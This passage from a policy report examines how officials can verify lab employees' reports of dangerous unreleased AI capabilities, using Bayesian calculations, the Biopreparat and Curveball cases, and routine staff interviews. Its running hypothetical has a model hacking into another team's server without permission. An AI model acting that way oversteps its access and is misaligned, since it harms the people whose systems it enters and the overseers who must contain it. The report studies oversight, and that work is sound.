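Eight cases are too few to support a success rate, and all of them became public. If an engineer called someone she trusted at CAISI, and the agency then quietly asked her company for another test, the table would not include it. The most useful employee reports may be the ones that stay confidential, because the source keeps her job and the company fixes the problem before anything happens. The table also omits employees who noticed something and told nobody, so it could understate or overstate how useful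 employees are.

At least one recent event suggests that officials know more than the public about what unreleased models can do. In late November 2026, people speculated that AI models had made mathematical discoveries that could weaken some encryption. In its statement on the 3 December meeting, the White House repeated what it called the government's assessment, that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials presumably needed some details of the discoveries to reach that assessment, but the White House did not say whether those details came from the companies, government testers or an employee.

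## How officials can check an employee's report

Suppose the engineer who watched an unreleased model break into another team's server writes to an official. She says her lab's new model can hack into well-defended networks on its own and could shut down a hospital. The official has never met her and cannot see the model, and her information may be out of date within weeks. He may miss the only early warning he will get if he ignores her, or raise a false alarm because she misread a log if he believes her too readily.

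### From the first message to a decision

The official first needs to establish that the employee has had access to the model. A payslip proves only that she works at the lab. He learns more by asking when she started using the model, what staff call it, which tools it had and who else could use it, because someone who has only heard about it will struggle to answer. These checks are harder, but still possible, if she is anonymous. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) designed an anonymous survey for staff at six labs, and relies on its recruitment method to confirm that they work there. The employee could also report through a lawyer who confirms her job but withholds her name, as Beri and Baker recommend. The official should not call the company, since that could expose her to retaliation.

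An official may also wonder about the employee's motives. In Beri and Baker's sample of successful reports, at least a third of the whistleblowers seem to have had a grudge. A grudge is therefore a poor reason to discard a report, though it does justify checking it.

Next he should separate what she saw from what she infers. She saw a repaired program and a log of the commands the model had run on the other team's server. She inferred that the flaw was previously unknown, that the model had found it unaided, and that a hospital would be just as vulnerable. Each inference needs its own check. A security specialist can look up whether the flaw was already on a public list. The model's instructions would show whether somebody had given it a hint. If the server's password was in a shared file, the model acted without permission but did not show much skill at hacking.

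An employee whose report relies on a log does not have to hand over the log, which may contain trade secrets. If she gives the date and the machine, the official can ask the company for that specific record, and the company will find it hard to reply with generalities. But such a precise request could reveal who had spoken to him. He could instead ask for a month of logs from several teams, which protects her better but gives his staff far more to read.

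A second source is most useful if they have different evidence from the first. The administrator of the other team's server would have his own record of the intrusion, whereas a colleague who heard the story from the engineer at lunch adds almost nothing. The two dozen Axios sources may partly depend on one another, since many of them were familiar with the same internal debates. An official can also make the second account less independent by telling that person what the first one said. He would do better to ask the administrator whether anything unusual had happened on his servers that spring.

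Finally, the official can try to get test results or have government staff run a test. The staff could give the model a copy of the server with the flaw intact, and then an unfamiliar system with different flaws. To get a meaningful result, they need the same version of the model the engineer used, with the same tools and a similar amount of computing power. If the lab supplies the public version with its filters on and it fails to break in, the internal version might still succeed.

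### Who could take each step today

| Step | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | California's Attorney General, federal agencies or members of Congress | AISI, informally | AI Office, through its secure reporting tool |
| Judge the technical claims | CAISI | AISI | AI Office |
| Find a second source | A congressional committee can call witnesses and subpoena records | A parliamentary committee can call witnesses | AI Office can demand documents from the company |
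| Test the model | CAISI, if the lab agrees | AISI, if the lab agrees | AI Office can evaluate a model that the AI Act covers |
| Make the lab act | No office has a standing power to halt an unreleased model | No office has a standing power to halt an unreleased model | The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market |

The US government has little technical capacity to check an employee's report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes the AI teams at CAISI, the defence research agency DARPA and the national laboratories as typically "small, overextended", and says most of the relevant expertise is outside government. An agency could borrow an outside expert, but the field is so small that many of the best candidates will have worked for the lab in question or for a competitor. CAISI also lacks proper funding and has no statute authorising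 it, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

Even a well-staffed office would have trouble deciding which test results should cause alarm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a framework OpenAI had proposed to US policymakers left the measurement methods, the thresholds and the institutions to assess models largely unspecified. Policymakers would have to develop much of the system themselves.

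Officials may also fail to act on a report they receive. Wasil and colleagues imagine a staffer who receives a worrying account of a model and does not know whom to tell. If he reaches a senior official, she may not see why a model that is good at AI research matters for national security, and may dismiss the report. They recommend plans that specify whom to call and which findings should trigger an emergency response.

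Britain has more testing experience. Its AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so its staff could probably design a good test of the engineer's claim within days. But they could not make a lab hand over the model.

The EU has the strongest formal powers, but it is unsettled whether the AI Act covers a model that only staff in San Francisco use. The power to withdraw a model from the market also achieves little if the company uses the model only internally.

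*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* lists four things that a government recipient needs: secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and authority to respond, and independence. None of these three governments clearly has an office with all four. An American official would probably have to take the report personally, ask CAISI for technical advice, and persuade either the lab to cooperate or a committee to issue a subpoena. That could take weeks even if everyone were willing.

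### How much one report should change an official's mind

The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose the official starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the lab has a model able to break into well-defended networks unaided. If the lab has such a model, there is a 30% chance that an employee reports it. If it does not, there is still a 3% chance of a report, because somebody may misread a result, exaggerate or lie.

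Imagine 2,000 labs in this position. Of the 100 that have such a model, 30 produce a report. Of the 1,900 that do not, 57 produce a false one. The official therefore receives 87 reports, of which 30, or about 34%, are true. The same calculation in terms of odds is

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

The odds start at 1 to 19. The report multiplies them by 0.30/0.03 = 10, giving 10 to 19, or a 34% probability. A second, independent report multiplies them by 10 again, giving 100 to 19, or about 84%.

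One report makes the claim almost seven times as likely as before, though it is still more likely to be false than true. The official would be equally wrong to announce that the lab has a dangerous model or to set the report aside as unproven.

The jump from 34% to 84% depends on the second report being independent. If the second employee only repeats what the first one told her, she is as likely to do so if the claim is false as if it is true, so the probability stays at 34%. Many real cases will fall in between. Suppose two colleagues saw the same log and discussed it before either spoke. Once the first has reported, the second also reports 60% of the time if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. Her report then raises the probability only to 39%.

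The results also depend heavily on how common false reports are.

| Chance of a report if the lab lacks the capability | After one report | After two independent reports | After no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 98% | 3.6% |
| 3% | 34% | 84% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, reports are as likely from labs without the capability as from labs with it, so the official learns nothing from them. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for AI. Large rewards or a burst of press coverage could make false reports more common. The SEC receives roughly 25,000 tips a year but gave awards to only 47 whistleblowers in its 2024 financial year, according to Beri and Baker. Some of the other tips were true, since a tip can be true without leading to a penalty, but an office for AI should expect to spend much of its time on reports that lead nowhere.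 If it recorded the outcome of each report, it could eventually estimate its false-report rate.

In every row, silence is weak evidence that a lab lacks the capability. With the original figures, hearing nothing lowers the probability that the lab has it only from 5% to about 3.7%, because labs that have the capability produce no report 70% of the time. An official who hears nothing from a lab for a year has little reason to be reassured. If employees reported 90% of real cases, silence would lower the probability to about 0.5%.

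A test can move the probability much further. Suppose a government test detects the capability 80% of the time when it exists and gives a false alarm 2% of the time. After one report, a positive result raises the probability from 34% to about 95%. A negative result lowers it to about 10%, which is still twice the original figure, so the official should not tell the engineer she was proved wrong when the testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability.

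What he does next should depend on how much it costs. As a rough rule, an action is worthwhile if

probability that the claim is true × harm the action would prevent > cost of the action

Suppose prompt action would prevent harm worth 1,000 units, and that asking the lab for its records costs 5 units, a government test 100 and a three-month pause 500. Asking for records is worthwhile if the probability of the harm is above 0.5%, testing if it is above 10% and a pause if it is above 50%. One report justifies a test but not a pause, while two independent reports justify both. Even if the false-report rate were 10%, a single report would still justify a test. On these figures, officials should ask labs for records even before any employee has spoken.

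### Biopreparat and Curveball

Governments have had to judge insiders' claims about hidden dangers before. Two cases about biological weapons ended very differently.

In 1974, the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian network of laboratories and factories that secretly developed biological weapons, which a 1972 treaty banned. It employed at least 30,000 people. Western governments had some warning when anthrax escaped in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 68 people, though the Soviet authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. But *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) argues that Western governments stopped taking the danger seriously after the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969. They closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and lost staff who understood the science. A senior British official called the threat "nebulous" in 1979, even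 after the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described an effort about ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed this. He had managed projects to turn glanders and the Marburg virus into weapons. Sergei Popov, who had run research divisions at two of the programme's main institutes, left for the West the same year. The three men had worked in different parts of the programme, so together they could describe far more of it than any one of them had seen.

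An Iraqi defector known as Curveball, whom American officials described as a chemical engineer, claimed that Iraq had built a fleet of mobile laboratories to make biological weapons undetected. Germany's intelligence service controlled access to him and passed on what he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. A presidential commission later found that the agency had not tried to validate his claims.

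In the late 1990s, American agencies judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. According to GPO's *Case Study*, the official text of the commission's chapter on Iraq, their joint estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq did have them and that it had mobile facilities. The agencies based the claim about mobile facilities mainly on Curveball, a source whose claims were false.

American contractors reproduced the design he had described and found that "it works", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*. But a chemical engineer can invent a workable laboratory without ever having seen it, so the result should have done little to raise confidence in his story. Similarly, if an expert agrees that a model could break into a network in the way a lab employee describes, that does not confirm that the model did so.

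*Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006) summarises an argument by the weapons expert Milton Leitenberg that the idea of Iraqi mobile laboratories may have started with a UN inspector, Scott Ritter. In 1998, Ritter told an Iraqi exile leader that he suspected Iraq might have them. If his suspicion then reached Western agencies through defectors, the agencies mistook an inspector's guess for inside information from Iraq. This is only a possible explanation, but the same thing could easily happen in AI, where researchers, journalists and officials repeat each other's rumours.

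After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched Iraq for banned weapons, questioned more than sixty people connected to Curveball's story. Many confirmed parts of what he had said about staff, an engineering centre and its legitimate work, but none provided evidence of a mobile weapons programme. Similarly, an engineer who correctly describes her team and the model's codename shows that she works at the lab, but she could still be wrong about what the model can do.

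| | Pasechnik and Alibek | Curveball |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | Senior positions inside the programme | Real knowledge of the surroundings, but not of any weapons programme |
| Access to the source | British and American officials could question them directly | The CIA could not question him before the war |
| Corroboration | Each other, from different parts of the programme | A workable design and true background details |
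| What officials were inclined to believe | That the threat was small | That Iraq was hiding weapons |

Officials' own wishes worked against Pasechnik and in Curveball's favour. Pasechnik told the British something that their government had spent years discounting, so his evidence had to be good. Curveball told American agencies what they already suspected, at a time when they were desperate for sources because UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998. Analysts also discounted early signs of unstable behaviour that his handlers had seen. In AI, an official who wants stricter regulation may accept the engineer's report too easily, while one who fears slowing the country's leading companies may find reasons to doubt it. Either could guard against this by writing down, before seeing the evidence, what result would change his mind.

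An AI report is easier to check than one about Biopreparat was, if the government has the necessary access. Biopreparat was hidden in a hostile country, but the engineer's lab is in San Francisco and the official can ask to visit. He may also be able to repeat the event she saw, which officials in London could not do for events at a Soviet weapons plant.

Other differences from the Soviet case make an AI lab employee's report harder to check. Two honest witnesses can disagree about what a model can do, because its ability depends on its tools and on how hard people try to bring it out, whereas a weapons factory either exists or does not. The Soviet programme also broke a treaty, which gave Western governments grounds for a complaint once they believed the defectors, while a lab may break no law by having a very capable model. Alibek's confirmation came three years after Pasechnik's warning.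 Over three years at the current pace, the tasks AI models can handle would become about 500 times as long.

### Interviewing employees before they volunteer

Governments can depend less on a single employee coming forward if they question employees routinely. Wasil and colleagues propose that an agency regularly interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, for instance every month. Interviewers would ask about the most impressive capabilities the researchers had seen, the most worrying ones for national security, how much AI was speeding up research, and the company's safety plans and culture. Inspectors in nuclear power and aviation already interview staff similarly.

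An employee who answers an official's question does not have to decide to become a whistleblower. If the agency speaks to ten people at a lab every month, the company will also find it harder to work out who disclosed something. The main advantage of asking may be that hearing nothing becomes stronger evidence that the lab lacks the capability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a round of interviews reveals the capability in 80% of labs that have it and raises a false alarm in 10% of those that do not. An alarm would raise the probability that a lab has the capability from 5% to about 30%, slightly less than one volunteered report would. A round with no alarm would lower it to 1.2%, compared with 3.7% when an official waits for reports and hears nothing.

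The interviews would take a modest amount of staff time. Ten a month at each of five labs comes to 600 a year. If each takes an interviewer a full day, including preparation and notes, three people could do them all. It would be harder to find three people who understand the technology, will work for a government salary and can keep the secrets of five competitors.

Some researchers will certainly talk. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers, including at least seven who worked at frontier companies. They were asked what they expected from automated research, how companies might respond, and where regulators should draw red lines. People may speak less freely about a secret test result than about these topics. The study recorded its interviews on Google's video service and transcribed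 them with software from OpenAI or Otter.AI, so a government asking about unreleased models at Google or OpenAI would need its own equipment.

Companies may coach their employees, so that the official hears the same rehearsed answers every month. Before he defected, Alibek was in charge of preparing Soviet biological facilities for a visit by American and British inspectors. If coaching meant that interviews revealed only 30% of real cases, with false alarms still at 10%, a round of interviews that raised no alarm would lower the probability of a real case only from 5% to 3.9%. An official who did not know about the coaching might feel reassured and end up worse off than if he had held no interviews.

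Officials can make rehearsal harder by choosing interviewees at random from a staff list and speaking to them without a company lawyer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends neutral settings and safety guarantees for the people interviewed, and estimates that governments could set up such interviews within a year. Asking about details also helps, because it is harder for ten employees to agree on a false account of which tests a model took, in which week, and who saw the results than to all say that the model raised no concerns. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal official about a material fact is generally a crime, which gives employees a good reason to refuse to follow a script.

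A central office would help with a different problem, how to handle a report once somebody makes it. In cybersecurity, a person who finds a software flaw can tell a coordinator, who warns those able to fix it before the flaw becomes public. An AI office could likewise collect evidence of dangerous capabilities from companies, outside researchers and employees, and pass the serious cases to the agency responsible for each danger. If the engineer's claim held up, for example, the agency that protects hospitals from cyberattacks could look for the same flaw in their systems before other models could exploit it.

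Such an office could also notice links between reports that separate recipients would miss. If five employees reported concerns about the same model to five different agencies, each agency might treat its source as independent, while a single office could find out that all five had attended the same meeting. Wasil and colleagues suggest at least one hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. The government could set up a new service or add specialists to the lines that the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency already run.

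The office would need permanent experts and very good security. A vague definition of what to report could also leave it with too many reports to handle, because companies would send in everything to avoid blame. If its director dismissed a true report, the employee might have no one else to report to. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* notes that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be better recipients for information in their own fields. A central office could keep a record of what each agency receives, so it could still spot repeated stories.

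Researchers have also proposed staff interviews as a way for one country to check whether another is keeping to an international AI agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) treats interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively cheap and quick to set up, because they do not need new chips or sensors. It also proposes letting employees read some of their employer's official claims in confidence. Used within a single country, this would let an employee notice when her company had misled the government.

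The method relies on how hard it is for many people to keep the same secret. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably omit many other employees who could reveal something. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well the method works, because a company or country could give forbidden work to a small, carefully vetted group. Limiting interviews to an agreed list of questions would protect trade secrets but could stop an interviewer from following up an unexpected answer.

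An employer could also prevent staff from contacting inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests regular in-person meetings to counter this. It also suggests combining interviews at AI developers with checks of documents, training records and possibly code. That combination would also suit domestic checks, because an interviewer who has read the training records can tell when an answer leaves something out.

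Governments' conclusions may also depend on a shared source. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China each run a verification effort, drawing on their intelligence services, and that a joint technical body send both of them everything it learns. If the two countries then reached the same conclusion, that would be weaker evidence than it seemed, because both might have relied on the same report from the joint body.

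Interviews will also become less useful as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people know what a lab is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company could leave this behaviour out or train it away, but someone would have to make that decision or do the training, and officials could interview that person.
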